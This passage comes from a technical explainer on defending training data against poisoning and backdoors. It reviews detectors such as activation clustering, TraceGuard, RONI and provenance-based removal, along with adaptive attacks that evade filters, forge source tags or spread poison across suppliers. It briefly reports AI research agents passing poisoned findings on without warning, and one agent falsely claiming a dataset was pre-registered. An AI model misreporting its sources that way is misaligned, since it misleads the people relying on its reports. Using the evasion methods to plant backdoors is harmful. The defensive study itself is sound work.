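Activation clustering also needs a trial model. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) use the values in the trial model's last hidden layer to split each class into two clusters. K-means splits clean classes too, so they suggest three ways to judge the result. The first is to compare the clusters' sizes, because clean classes tended to split about evenly, while poison formed a smaller cluster. The second is to measure how well separated the clusters are. The third is to train a new model without one cluster and use it to classify that cluster's records. If it assigns most of them to a different class, their labels are probably wrong.

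In tests on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, the split put poisoned and clean records in different clusters more than 99% of the time. It would probably do worse on the spam purchase, because splitting 80,200 messages in two is more likely to separate two broad topics than to isolate 200 messages. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that the method also fails with subtle triggers, such as a single changed pixel in a CIFAR-10 image.

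Spectral signatures also performed poorly against later attacks. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the poisoned images have plausible labels and no visible trigger. The researchers specified which class contained the 100 poisoned images and let the defence flag 135 images. It found none of the poisoned images for most pairs of classes, and almost half in the best case.

These methods are still in use. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies spectral signatures to models of program code, where attacks worked every time with as little as 1% poison. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) still cites 2018 work by Tran and Paudice as its examples of defences before training. But the early tests used small datasets, often with poison making up 5% or more of a class, so their high detection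 rates are a poor guide to performance on a modern training set.

The scores differ in what they require and in the kind of poison they are likely to miss.

| Score | What it needs | Poison it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from a robust centre | Features or an existing encoder | Ordinary-looking records |
| Distance to neighbours | The same, preferably with trusted data | Groups of near-copies |
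| Disagreement with neighbours' labels | The same, plus labels | Mislabelled records close together |
| Spectral signature | Labels, a trial model, and a limit on the amount of poison | Rare poison, weakly learned backdoors |
| Activation clustering | Labels, a trial model, and a way to judge the clusters | Rare poison, subtle triggers |

### TraceGuard

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, September 2026) describes a filter for datasets of pictures with captions or other text. The filter needs no trial model because it uses the existing encoders of CLIP, a public model that embeds pictures and text so that the two can be compared. The researchers reason that a small amount of poison can change a model only if many poisoned records push it in the same direction, so those records should have something in common even if each one looks normal.

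Suppose an attacker adds the same product name to the captions of photographs of beaches, kitchens and streets. TraceGuard takes one of the beach photographs and finds the ten most similar pictures. Their captions are about sand and sea, so the poisoned caption has less in common with them than a normal caption would. The average similarity is called neighbour support:

S(i) = (1/k) × Σ similarity(caption i, caption j)

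The sum covers the k = 10 pictures j most similar to picture i. The filter also does this in reverse, starting from similar captions and comparing their pictures, and calculates four other measures.

| Measure | What it compares | Suspicious if |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour support, in both directions | A record's caption or picture with those of its neighbours | Low |
| Neighbour disagreement | The records reached through similar pictures and then similar captions, or in the opposite order | High |
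| Support gap | Closeness to the same neighbours in pictures and in text | High |
| Phrase frequency | How much of the dataset contains the record's most common phrase | High |
| Erasure gain | Neighbour support before and after deleting a phrase from the caption | High |

No single measure worked for every attack, and harmless records can also have extreme values. TraceGuard therefore combines the measures into five rankings and counts how many place each record in the top 10%. It picks a cut-off where this count drops, then checks whether the suspicious records share a phrase that is uncommon elsewhere. If they do, it can add lower-ranked records with the phrase and drop suspicious ones without it. The method doesn't require knowing how much of the data is poisoned.

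The researchers tested TraceGuard in 19 attack configurations, where it removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned records and 5.4% of the clean ones. After training on the filtered data, the attack worked no more than 1% of the time in 13 configurations. The improvement depended on which records TraceGuard removed, not just how many. In one attack, BadCLIP++, the attack worked about 4% of the time after TraceGuard's filtering, but more than 87% of the time when the same number of records were removed at random or by other measures.

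A high detection rate did not always stop the attack. In ToxicTextCLIP, TraceGuard removed 91.3% of the poison, but the attack's success rate rose from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate test, the attack succeeded 79% of the time when only the poison TraceGuard had detected was removed and 1.6% of the time when all the poison was removed, so the few records TraceGuard missed were evidently enough to keep the attack working.

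TraceGuard also failed when poison was rare, missing BadCLIP++ at each of the four poisoning rates the researchers tested between zero and 5%. It discarded 5% to 10% of the data in poison-free datasets from a single source, and 20% of the data in one that mixed several sources. Its results depended on the choice of encoder, and it worked less well against several attacks at once or against attackers who adapted to it.

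Filtering sometimes made the model worse at its normal task. Against an attack called MP-Nav, it reduced the attack's success rate by 94 percentage points but also reduced performance on clean tasks by 14 points. Clean performance fell slightly more with a comparison filter that was given the list of poisoned records and removed the same total number of records, so the drop was probably not due to a poor choice of records.

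### Poison in crowdsourced fine-tuning data

Another September study, *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026), had much worse results. It looked at companies that fine-tune models on conversations contributed by users. The attacker is one of those users and wants the finished model to reveal what others contributed. Each poisoned example is a request for a question on some topic, such as matrices, answered with a suitable mathematics question. Training on these examples makes the model more likely to repeat other people's questions when someone makes a similar request.

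The researchers added 100 such examples to 5,040 ordinary ones. The share of other users' questions that a 14-billion-parameter model could be made to reproduce almost word for word rose from 2.4% to 8.4%. After removing duplicates, they tried to find the poison with three programs that detect unusual text (CVDD, DATE and SIK). They applied each to the instructions, the responses, and both together, and flagged the 2% of examples with the highest scores.

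| Detector | Instructions: precision / share found | Responses: precision / share found | Both: precision / share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | 0% / 0% | 36.9% / 38.8% | 13.6% / 14.3% |
| DATE | 2.0% / 40.0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| SIK | 0% / 0% | 2.0% / 2.0% | 0% / 0% |

Five of the nine configurations found nothing. DATE's 40% is less impressive than it looks because many of the poisoned instructions were probably identical, so few remained after deduplication. The figures are consistent with DATE finding two of five poisoned instructions.

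CVDD did best on the responses, perhaps because a question is an unusual response in a dataset of solutions. Removing 39% of the poisoned examples would still leave about 61, and in several experiments 50 had worked about as well as 100.

Removing duplicates may also have hidden the best clue, that many instructions followed the same template. A count of repeated phrases, like those used in exploratory analysis, might have revealed this. Furukawa and Oprea didn't report such a test, and an attacker could evade it by varying the wording.

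### Why the two studies differ so much

TraceGuard can compare a picture with the text that describes it. Many of the attacks in its tests teach a false connection between the two, which tends to leave a mismatch. The crowdsourced examples are text only and contain nothing false. Each contains a reasonable request and a reasonable mathematics question, and the harm comes from what the model learns to do with similar requests.

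Li, Xiao and colleagues designed TraceGuard to find groups of records that reinforce one another, whereas CVDD, DATE and SIK look for unusual text in general. TraceGuard also had no fixed limit on how much it could remove, and it removed up to 16% of the clean data in one attack, while the text detectors could flag only 2% of the examples.

Each team also had a reason to choose tests that suited its argument, since one was proposing a defence and the other an attack. TraceGuard can't run on text alone, so a direct comparison isn't possible. The 98.4% is therefore good evidence for image-text data with a fairly large share of poison, but little evidence for a text dataset with a few hundred bad records.

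### Language models as screeners

A developer could also ask a language model to judge whether each record is suspicious. The two September studies give little reason to rely on this method yet, although a model can recognise a wrong label or a strange instruction without seeing other examples.

Furukawa and Oprea used a language model to assess each example for relevance to the task, responsiveness, safety, privacy and respect for safeguards. It flagged 4.1% of the poisoned examples, and only 1.7% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. Picking examples at random would have been slightly more precise, since about 1.9% of the whole dataset was poisoned. The model assessed one example at a time, so it could not detect that many of them followed the same pattern.

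The TraceGuard study tested VDC, an older filter that uses models that read both pictures and text to check whether the two match. VDC removed 46.9% of the poison on average, along with 23.0% of the clean data. It removed 99.2% of the poison in one attack and none in another. This range fits its method, which should work well when a caption is plainly wrong and badly when every picture and caption plausibly match.

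These tests covered only one prompt for text and one filter for image-text data, so a stronger model or a better prompt might do much better. A prompt that described the privacy attack would probably have caught more of it, but defenders rarely know which attack to describe. Computing power also limits screening. As a rule of thumb, reading a token takes about a third of the computing needed to train on it, so screening a whole pretraining corpus with a model as large as the one to be trained would add about a third to the computing needed for training. A smaller screening model would need less computing but might miss more poisoned records.

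### Why most flagged records are clean

Even a much better detector than these would have the low precision already seen in the spam example, and the problem grows as poison becomes rarer. Precision depends on the share of poison found, r, the false-positive rate, f, and the poisoned share of the data, p:

precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

Suppose a detector finds 90% of the poison and wrongly flags 1% of clean records.

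| | Spam purchase | Web corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 100,000 | 100 million |
| Poisoned records | 200 | 250 |
| Poisoned records flagged | 180 | 225 |
| Clean records flagged | 998 | About 1 million |
| Precision | 15% | 0.02% |
| Time to check them at 10 seconds each | 3.3 hours | 2,800 hours |

The same detector is useful to the spam company but nearly useless for finding poison by hand in the web corpus. For half of the flagged web documents to be poisoned, the detector could wrongly flag only about one clean document in 444,000. The spam company would need a false-positive rate of about 0.18% for the same precision, which is much more realistic. It could also raise its precision by searching only a suspicious supplier's messages, where a larger share is poisoned.

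These figures treat all flagged records alike. If poisoned records tend to have the highest scores, reviewers who start at the top of the list will find them sooner. But the highest scores often belong to harmless but unusual records, such as broken files or pages in a rare language.

A developer with plenty of data could delete every flagged document without checking it. In the web corpus, this would remove 1% of the documents and leave 25 poisoned ones. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 100 poisoned documents were not enough to create a backdoor, so the deletion might well defeat an attack of that size. But the attacker could plant ten times as many documents, and the ToxicTextCLIP result shows that a few remaining poisoned records can sometimes be enough.

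### What wrongful removal costs

A detector that looks for unusual records is more likely to wrongly flag messages in a rare dialect, photographs of people from a small minority, or descriptions of an uncommon disease. Losing a random 1% of the data would rarely matter, but removing these records leaves the model with fewer examples of the cases that were already hardest to learn.

An overall false-positive rate can hide this. Suppose 1,000 of the 99,800 clean messages in the spam purchase are in a dialect that the encoder represents poorly, and a detector flags 30% of them. If it also flags 698 (0.7%) of the other 98,800, it produces 998 false positives, the same 1% as before. The company would lose nearly a third of the clean messages in that dialect while thinking it had lost very little. The finished filter might then wrongly block more mail from people who write in that dialect.

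In tests on clean data, TraceGuard removed 20% of the mixed dataset but no more than 10% of any single source, which suggests that mixing sources can increase false positives. Records from a smaller source may look out of place only because most of the data is different. Li, Xiao and colleagues warn that unequal removal rates could change the make-up of the remaining data, and that removing a record does not prove that its contributor meant harm.

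Scores based on labels can wrongly flag a different kind of record, one that is correctly labelled but resembles another class. For example, a real bank may send a message about a refund that looks very much like a scam. Its correct label is "legitimate", but most of its neighbours are spam, so the neighbour rule would flag it. These borderline messages are among the most useful for training a spam filter because they show how legitimate mail differs from spam. Relabelling them as spam is worse than deleting them because it trains the filter to block real mail from banks.

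Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu expected such mistakes to do little harm because the rule should change a similar share of correct labels in each class. This was reasonable for their datasets, where the two classes were similar in size. In the spam purchase, legitimate messages outnumber spam by four to one, so a borderline spam message will tend to have more legitimate neighbours. The rule would probably relabel more spam as legitimate than the reverse.

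Before deleting anything, the company can calculate the share of flagged messages for each language, region and customer group. If one group's share is unusually high, staff can read a sample of its flagged messages. They can also score that group's messages only against one another, so that dialect alone doesn't make a message suspicious. This requires enough messages from the group, and it makes a small group easier to poison because a few bad records can change what looks normal.

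## Combining source records with statistical tests

The company in the spam example can raise its detector's 15% precision without improving the detector, because it knows who supplied each message. *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2017) argues that an attacker can usually compromise only some of the sources, because compromising all of them would take too much time and money. Poison therefore tends to come from a few accounts, devices or suppliers, and it makes up a larger share of their data than of the whole dataset.

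### Testing each supplier separately

Suppose the company first compares the whole purchase, which is 19.8% spam, with 100,000 trusted messages, which are 20.0% spam. The difference divided by its typical chance variation, z, is about 1.1. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time, so the company has no reason to investigate.

It then compares each supplier with the other four. C has 19.0% spam and the others have 20.0%, so z is about 3.2 and the p-value is 0.0015, well below the 0.01 threshold that the Bonferroni correction sets for five tests. The other suppliers each have a z of about 0.8 and pass.

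The company can now run its record detector on C's messages alone. The detector still finds 180 of the 200 poisoned messages but wrongly flags 198 clean ones instead of 998, so its precision rises to 48%. At ten seconds a message, checking the flagged messages takes about an hour instead of more than three. If the lineage records also name the labeller, the company can narrow the search further.

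| Group tested | Compared with | Spam share | z | Detector's precision in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole purchase | 100,000 trusted messages | 19.8% | 1.1 | 15% |
| Supplier C | The other four suppliers | 19.0% | 3.2 | 48% |
| Labeller 3 at C | All other labellers | 16.0% | 6.9 | 79% |

The number of poisoned messages is 200 in every row, but the amount of clean data around them shrinks. If an attacker relabels k spam messages in a group of n, the honest spam share is p, and there is plenty of data to compare with, then

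z ≈ k / √(n × p × (1 − p))

A group a quarter of the size therefore gives about twice the z, as long as it still contains all the poison. If the attacker had used all four of C's labelling accounts, for 50 messages each, each account would have a z of only about 1.5, and the test by supplier would work better. The company can run both sets of tests if it chooses them beforehand and corrects for all 25 tests. That correction lowers the p-value limit to 0.002, and C still fails the test.

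### When suppliers differ for honest reasons

The comparison between suppliers assumes that they all collect similar mail. Suppose that B's customers mostly use free e-mail services and that 24% of its messages have always been spam. B would get a z-score of about 13 and C about 6, so the company would investigate B first, even though B is honest.

*Like Oil and Water* (2025) describes a related conflict in training. Some methods improve a model's results on groups of records it handles badly but have trouble distinguishing legitimate records from poison.

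Comparing each supplier with its own history avoids the problem with B, whose share of spam has not changed, but makes C harder to catch. As calculated earlier, z just misses the limit for five tests when C is compared with one past delivery of 20,000 messages. With four past deliveries, or 80,000 trusted messages, z is again about 3.2. The company therefore needs a long history it has good reason to trust, and it has none for a new supplier.

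### Spreading the poison and forging its source

An attacker who knows that the messages are grouped by supplier can relabel 40 at each supplier instead of 200 at one. All five suppliers then have 19.8% spam, so none stands out. Comparing each with an earlier delivery of the same size gives a z of about 0.5, and pooling the whole purchase gives 1.1, as before.

To spread poisoned records across five companies, an attacker needs access to all five, which is much harder than finding one dishonest labeller. The same tactic is easy where anyone can become a source. One person could open 200 accounts on a crowdsourcing site and submit one poisoned record from each. Grouping records by something harder to fake, such as the bank account that receives the payments, might put those 200 records back in one group.

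Forged source tags can also defeat the test, so grouping by source is only as reliable as the protection of the tags. In the earlier example, the attacker swapped the tags on the 200 poisoned messages with those on 200 clean messages from A, B, D and E. If the attacker chose the clean messages at random, about 40 would be spam, and C's apparent spam share would rise to 19.2%. C would then pass the corrected test, with a p-value of about 0.017. If the attacker chose only clean spam messages, C would appear to have exactly 20.0% spam and the other suppliers 19.75%, and all five would pass.

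### Reject On Negative Impact

Comparing spam shares won't reveal an attack that leaves them unchanged. Another approach is to measure how the data affects a trained model. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) did this one message at a time, using a method they called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI).

One attack on SpamBayes, a widely used spam filter, added spam containing tens of thousands of ordinary words to the training data. A filter trained on such messages learns to associate those words with spam and starts blocking legitimate mail. When attack messages made up 1% of the training data, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate messages.

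To test a suspect message, RONI draws 20 training messages and 50 test messages at random. It trains one filter on the 20 and another on the 20 plus the suspect, then compares their mistakes on the test messages. It repeats this five times and averages the results. Every attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A threshold between these values caught all the attack messages and flagged none of the 120 ordinary ones.

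This was a small test of a very conspicuous attack. RONI failed against a focused attack, in which the attacker sends spam containing words likely to appear in one particular future message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The spam makes the filter more likely to misclassify that message, but the message is not among the test messages, so the attack looks harmless.

Testing single records also becomes less informative as the training set grows. Adding one message can noticeably change a filter trained on 20 messages but has little effect on one trained on 100,000. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) notes that deleting a record often has more effect once other records from its group have been removed. Removing the whole group at once can therefore reveal harm that tests of single records miss.

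### Removing one source at a time

Baracaldo and colleagues applied this idea to groups defined by provenance and believed they were the first to use provenance to filter out poison before training. The developer picks a field in the provenance records that is likely to separate poison from clean data, such as device, user account or firmware version. All records with the same value form a segment. For each segment, the developer trains one model on all the untrusted data and another on the same data without that segment, then tests both on trusted data. If the model trained without the segment is more accurate, the developer permanently removes the segment before testing the next.

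In the spam example, the company would test five segments, whereas RONI would have to test 100,000 messages.

The researchers simulated devices that each contributed the same number of records, either all honest or all poisoned. They used artificial data with two classes and an attack that changed labels and moved records closer to the other class. The figures below are the average accuracies of the finished models. The version of RONI compared here sets its threshold from trusted data. The last column shows the accuracy of a model trained only on the clean records.

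| Records per device | Devices compromised | No defence | RONI | Removal by source | Clean records only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 68.4% | 73.5% | 80.2% | 87.3% |
| 10 | 30% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 66.5% | 88.8% |
| 50 | 10% | 85.8% | 89.0% | 83.4% | 93.1% |
| 50 | 30% | 50.2% | 50.6% | 73.0% | 92.6% |
| 70 | 10% | 87.8% | 90.1% | 88.0% | 92.9% |
| 70 | 30% | 51.0% | 52.2% | 72.8% | 93.0% |

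When the attacker controlled 30% of the devices, RONI was nearly useless, while removal by source recovered about half of the lost accuracy. But with 50 records per device and 10% of devices compromised, removal by source did worse than no defence. It removes a segment if doing so improves performance at all, so it can easily discard all of an honest device's records by chance.

The method also needs a lot of trusted data. In a test with 1,000 training records, it began to help with 120 trusted records and came close to perfect detection with 280. In another test, models were trained to distinguish handwritten fours from zeros using 120 images, 20 of them poisoned. The method did nearly as well as perfect detection once it had 150 trusted images, but a developer with more trusted images than untrusted ones could simply train on the trusted ones.

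### Setting a threshold and reducing the cost

The group's follow-up, *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*, covers sensor networks. In one example, a factory releases a harmful chemical near air-quality sensors on clean days so that a model won't associate the chemical with bad air. The sensors sign their readings correctly and the provenance records are accurate, but the readings are misleading.

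This version first measures how much accuracy changes when the developer adds or removes a segment's worth of data known to be clean. It does this 20 times and removes an untrusted segment only if doing so improves accuracy by more than the average change plus one standard deviation. The method still helped when 70% of the devices were compromised, whereas in the first paper's test with 100 records per device, it had stopped helping at 50%.

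One standard deviation is a low threshold. If the changes follow a normal distribution, about 16% of honest segments will exceed it by chance. A company with four honest suppliers would have about an even chance of discarding at least one of them. Raising the threshold would reduce this risk but let more poisoned data through.

When data comes from many sources, removing one may make no measurable difference. A method proposed in the follow-up is to pick 10 to 20 segments at random, train with and without the suspect segment added to them, and average the results over several trials. This makes each source's effect easier to see, and the models train faster.

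Training a model for every source still takes a lot of computation. *Delta-Influence* (2024) describes retraining methods as fairly accurate but too computationally demanding even for moderately large models. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) reduces the computation by testing groups of sources before individual ones. In one experiment, the researchers divided reviewers into 308 groups of up to 1,000 and placed 15 poisoned reviewers in two of the groups. The method identified the two groups well, even with too few trained models to identify the individual reviewers. A developer could then examine those groups more closely. For a large language model, even this would probably be practical only with much smaller trial models.

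### Working without trusted data

Baracaldo and colleagues also propose a version for developers with no trusted data. The developer randomly splits each segment's records between a training set and an evaluation set. To test a segment, the developer leaves that segment's records out of both sets, because otherwise a dishonest source could influence its own evaluation.

In a small simulation, removing a compromised source's records from only the training set lowered the model's measured accuracy from 82% to 78%, because the improved model disagreed with the poisoned records still in the evaluation set. This made the source look honest. Removing its records from both sets raised accuracy from 82% to 93%, and the method identified the source as compromised. Lineage data is necessary for this step because it shows which evaluation records came from the source.

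Two compromised sources can still protect each other. In a simulation from the follow-up, source A moved the boundary between two classes, and source B supplied wrongly labelled records that lay between the new boundary and the true one. Removing A lowered accuracy from 89% to 78%, because the corrected model's predictions didn't match B's wrong labels. B could similarly make an honest source look poisoned.

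The proposed remedy is to retest the other sources each time the method finds a compromised one. B's own records still look like poison, so the method can detect B first, then A when it retests. With k sources, this takes up to about k² tests instead of k. That means up to about 25 tests for five suppliers and a million for a thousand accounts.

In tests on handwritten digits, the method without trusted data improved the model only when less than 25% of the data was poisoned. At 25%, too much of the evaluation data was wrong for the method to help.

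### Giving doubtful sources less weight

A source can be somewhat unreliable and still useful. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, keep every source but give some of them less influence on the model. For each source i, they calculate a discrepancy dᵢ, which is the largest difference any model of the chosen type could have between its error on that source and its error on a small trusted dataset. They then choose weights αᵢ that add up to 1 and make the following as small as possible:

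Σᵢ αᵢdᵢ + λ × √( Σᵢ αᵢ² / mᵢ )

Here mᵢ is the number of records from source i. The first part is small when most of the weight goes to sources that resemble the trusted data. The second part is small when each source's weight is proportional to its size, which stops the method from relying on one or two sources. λ sets the balance between the two parts, and the developer chooses it by testing on the trusted data.

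One test of this approach used Amazon reviews of 957 products to predict whether a review was positive. The data for each product included 100 trusted reviews of it and 100 reviews of every other product. A model trained on the trusted reviews alone had an error rate of 30.1%, compared with 31.2% for one trained on all the reviews. Nobody had tampered with the data, but the differences between products outweighed the benefit of the extra reviews. Weighting the data reduced the error to 28.9%.

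A second experiment used photographs of animals from 59 sources, some of which the researchers corrupted, for instance by shuffling labels or blurring pictures. With 50 corrupted sources, weighting did significantly better than training on everything in 468 of 510 comparisons and was never significantly worse. With ten corrupted sources, it did better in only 115, and the rest showed no significant difference.

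This method would barely reduce supplier C's weight. Relabelling 1% of C's messages can change any filter's error rate on them by at most one percentage point, so C's discrepancy would hardly rise.

### Why a backdoor can escape

Comparing accuracy with and without a source may not reveal a backdoor. The 2017 paper considers only attackers who want to reduce overall accuracy. The follow-up mentions backdoors as a danger, but its tests also measure overall performance.

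Suppose the company trains one filter with C's data and one without. If the trigger is an invented string, no trusted message contains it, so the backdoor causes no errors in the test. Removing C also removes 19,800 correctly labelled messages, which may make the filter slightly worse. The method would then keep C because its data appears to help.

"Parking rebate" is easier to catch because it occurs in ordinary mail. In the trusted delivery of 20,000 messages from the earlier example, 57 spam messages contain it. If the backdoor lets them all through, the filter's error rate rises by up to 0.29 percentage points. The company might notice the increase, but the improvement from C's honest messages could hide it.

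A better use of the filter trained without C may be to apply it to C's own messages and look for disagreements with C's labels. If the filter classifies 98% of messages correctly, it would mark as spam about 516 of the 16,200 messages that C labels legitimate, and 196 of those would be poisoned. An honest supplier with 16,000 messages labeled legitimate would have about 320 disagreements, so C would stand out. The 516 messages would also make a good list for human review, since 38% of them are poisoned.

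This method should work even with an invented trigger, because the filter has never learned the backdoor and classifies the message by its other words, but neither paper by Baracaldo and colleagues tests this. The method also requires the other suppliers' data to be clean, and honest suppliers may have more disagreements if their mail is unusual.

### Auditing datasets that AI agents find

A developer who finds a dataset online may know little about its publisher and have no earlier deliveries to compare it with. Gyevnár and colleagues tested source and content checks together for this situation in July 2026, in the experiment with tampered research datasets mentioned earlier. The AI agents searched for data and analysed it to answer research questions, but nobody trained a model on it.

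The researchers altered copies of existing datasets to support false conclusions and wrote misleading descriptions for them. They put the copies in private repositories on four data-sharing platforms and made them appear public to the agents. The agents were Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, running on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

In 49.56% of the first 450 runs, the agent's report contained the poisoned findings without warning. Agents flagged a problem in only 6% of runs, and in most of those they blamed faulty methods instead of deliberate manipulation. One agent falsely claimed that a poisoned dataset came from a pre-registered study. More critical instructions reduced the attack's success but did not reliably improve detection. Part of the reduction came from agents not finding or downloading the poisoned dataset.

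A second set of 450 runs compared three conditions, with 150 runs each. In the first, the agents had only a short research question. In the second, they also had instructions to act as a rigorous and sceptical scientist. The third added a provenance audit, in which the agent had to:

- look for credible papers that used the dataset
- check signs of popularity, such as downloads and stars
- look for statistical anomalies
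- compare the dataset with others on the same subject
- consider whether someone had manipulated it on purpose

| | Question only | Sceptical scientist | Scientist and audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent used the poisoned dataset | 86.0% | 80.7% | 40.0% |
| Attack succeeded at least partly | 77.3% | 55.3% | 8.7% |
| Agent flagged the dataset | 8.0% | 30.7% | 77.3% |

No attack fully succeeded with the audit, whereas 16.67% did with the sceptical instructions alone. The agent identified the problem as deliberate poisoning in 58.67% of runs. Detection rose to 96% when a dataset counted as flagged if any of the three agents flagged it, though this rule would presumably also increase false alarms. The audit produced three wrong recommendations against legitimate data, a false-positive rate of 2%, because the data contained real anomalies.

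The researchers also used odds ratios to measure how strongly each check predicted that the agent would rate a dataset as high-risk. A ratio of 1 would mean no connection.

| Check | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Conflict with related datasets | About 648 |
| Statistical anomalies | About 145 |
| Lack of credible papers | About 33 |
| Weak signs of popularity | About 30 |

The order of the predictors is more informative than the exact ratios, because ratios this large from 150 runs are likely to be unstable. Because the agents produced the final rating themselves by combining the results of the checks, the ratios show which results influenced them most, not how well each check would detect poison on its own. The explicit warning about manipulation was not among the strongest predictors, but the researchers think it may have made the agents more willing to suspect an attack.

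Comparison with related datasets had an advantage in this experiment because the poisoned datasets were altered copies, and the agents could often find the originals. A company buying private data from a supplier may have nothing similar to compare it with. The experiment also used only tables, and poisoned text or images may be harder to recognise.

The origin checks relied on public signs of trust rather than hashes or signed records, and some of those signs are easy to fake. Three of the four platforms count downloads by the dataset's owner, so an attacker can make a new dataset look popular with almost no effort.

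## Poisoned data that passes the checks

In most of the experiments described so far, the attacker did not know which checks would be run on the data. An adaptive attacker knows the checks and looks for poison with a property they don't measure. Each record may stay within the range a filter accepts, or the planted pattern may resemble a natural one. The harmful content the model learns may not appear in any record, or it may be an ordinary but false sentence.

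### Records that stay within the accepted range

Filters that delete unusual records work well against attackers who don't try to evade them. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) found that none of the existing attacks they tested could get past the filters they considered. They then designed three attacks to evade those filters.

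The defender in their experiments scores every record, deletes the most unusual 5% of each class and trains a linear classifier, which simply adds up weighted features. There were five ways to score a record:

- its distance from the centre of its class
- its distance from that centre along the line between the two classes
- how badly a trial model fits it
- how far it departs from the main directions in which the data varies
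- its distance from its fifth-nearest neighbour

The attacker could add poisoned data equal to at most 3% of the clean data, but knew the clean data, the test data and the training method. The last column below gives the error rate under whichever filter worked best.

| Dataset | Error with clean data | Error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten ones and sevens | 0.7% | Little change |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | 1.3% | 8% |
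| Enron e-mails, spam or not | 2.9% | 24% |
| IMDB film reviews, positive or negative | 11.9% | 29% |

This poison gets past two kinds of filter. Some filters score a record by its neighbours or by how well a model fits it, so poisoned records that resemble one another look normal. Others measure how far each record is from the average of its class. Adding 3% poison barely moves that average, and the attacker chooses the most damaging records within the permitted distance.

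Poison making up 3% of the data can add 21 percentage points of error because training minimises a smooth measure of loss that has no upper limit for a single record, so a few records can change the model a lot. If training directly minimised the number of mistakes instead, the same poison could add at most 0.03/0.97, or about 3.1 points, to the error on the training data.

The same three researchers had published a more reassuring result a year earlier. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculated a limit on the damage that any attack could do by adding records, including attacks nobody has thought of. For a model with parameters θ, the limit is

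U(θ) = average loss on clean data + ε × largest loss on any record the filter accepts

Here ε is the amount of poison relative to the clean data. No poisoned record that survives the filter can add more than the largest loss possible for a record the filter accepts. The researchers searched for the θ that minimizes U.

The limit holds if the model does about as well on new data as on its clean training data and the filter does not delete clean records that matter much. The calculation also requires a type of loss that rules out neural networks.

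Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the filter the true centre of each class, which a real defender wouldn't know. On the digits and the photographs of dogs and fish, no attack they tried pushed the error above 4%, even with 30% poison, and the guaranteed limits were 7% and 10%. When the filter had to estimate the centres from the poisoned data, the guarantee remained useful up to about 5% poison. At 30%, an attack shifted the centres and raised the error to 40% on the digits and 22% on the photographs. On the film reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23% even when the filter had the true centres.

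So the later attacks did not break the earlier guarantee. In both papers, the two image datasets were fairly safe from small amounts of poison and the film reviews were easy to attack. Koh and colleagues suspect that text is more vulnerable because it has more features (89,527 for the film reviews) and its classes are harder to separate. The guarantee can be used to compare filters beforehand, but a defender can't calculate it for a dataset that may be poisoned, because the calculation needs the clean data.

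These results concern linear models and attacks on overall accuracy, and Koh and colleagues left open whether their attacks would work on neural networks. The specific numbers are now mainly of historical interest, but the results are still a good reason to distrust any filter tested only against attackers who didn't know about it.

Restricting who may contribute is probably the best remaining defence. The Enron attack needed about 124 messages alongside 4,137 clean ones, which is a lot for one account if the company limits records per account. Measuring distance only from trusted records, as described earlier, also helps, though it is unclear whether a small trusted set is enough. A person might notice what the filters miss, because normal-looking word counts may not correspond to any grammatical sentence.

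### Planted patterns that look natural

Suppose supplier B's customers include a car-park operator that sends 200 genuine notices about parking rebates. Every label is correct and nobody has tampered with the data. A filter trained on these messages may still learn that "parking rebate" is a sign of legitimate mail. A spammer who discovers this can use the phrase to get past the filter, just as if an accomplice had planted it.

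Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that, without some assumption about the data or the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor trigger from any other feature of the data.

They support this with two examples from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In the first, they pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures and left the labels alone. The trained model was then more likely to classify a picture of something else as "cat" when they added a hat to it. The altered training pictures were at least somewhat realistic and correctly labelled, so it is unclear why a detector should flag them. In the second, they left the training data unchanged, and adding a tennis ball to a picture was still enough to make the model classify it as "tennis ball", because of how tennis balls happen to appear in ImageNet.

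Every detector therefore relies on an assumption, whether or not its designers state it. Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by what they assume.

| Assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean records look different inside a trained model | The attacker shapes the poison to avoid this |
| The trigger has a certain form, such as being small | The trigger is large but natural, like a hat |
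| Poisoned records don't help the model with clean ones | The poisoned records have correct labels |
| Common patterns are enough for good accuracy | The model also needs rare patterns |

Spectral signatures and activation clustering depend on the assumption in the first row. Esfandiari and colleagues avoid assumptions about the trigger but assume that the data source was once clean.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define the strength of a feature as

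s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

where g(k) is how strongly a model favours the given label, on average, for records with the feature when its training data contained k other such records. One more picture of a rare breed of dog helps a model recognise that breed a lot, so the breed is a strong feature. One more picture with grass in it changes very little.

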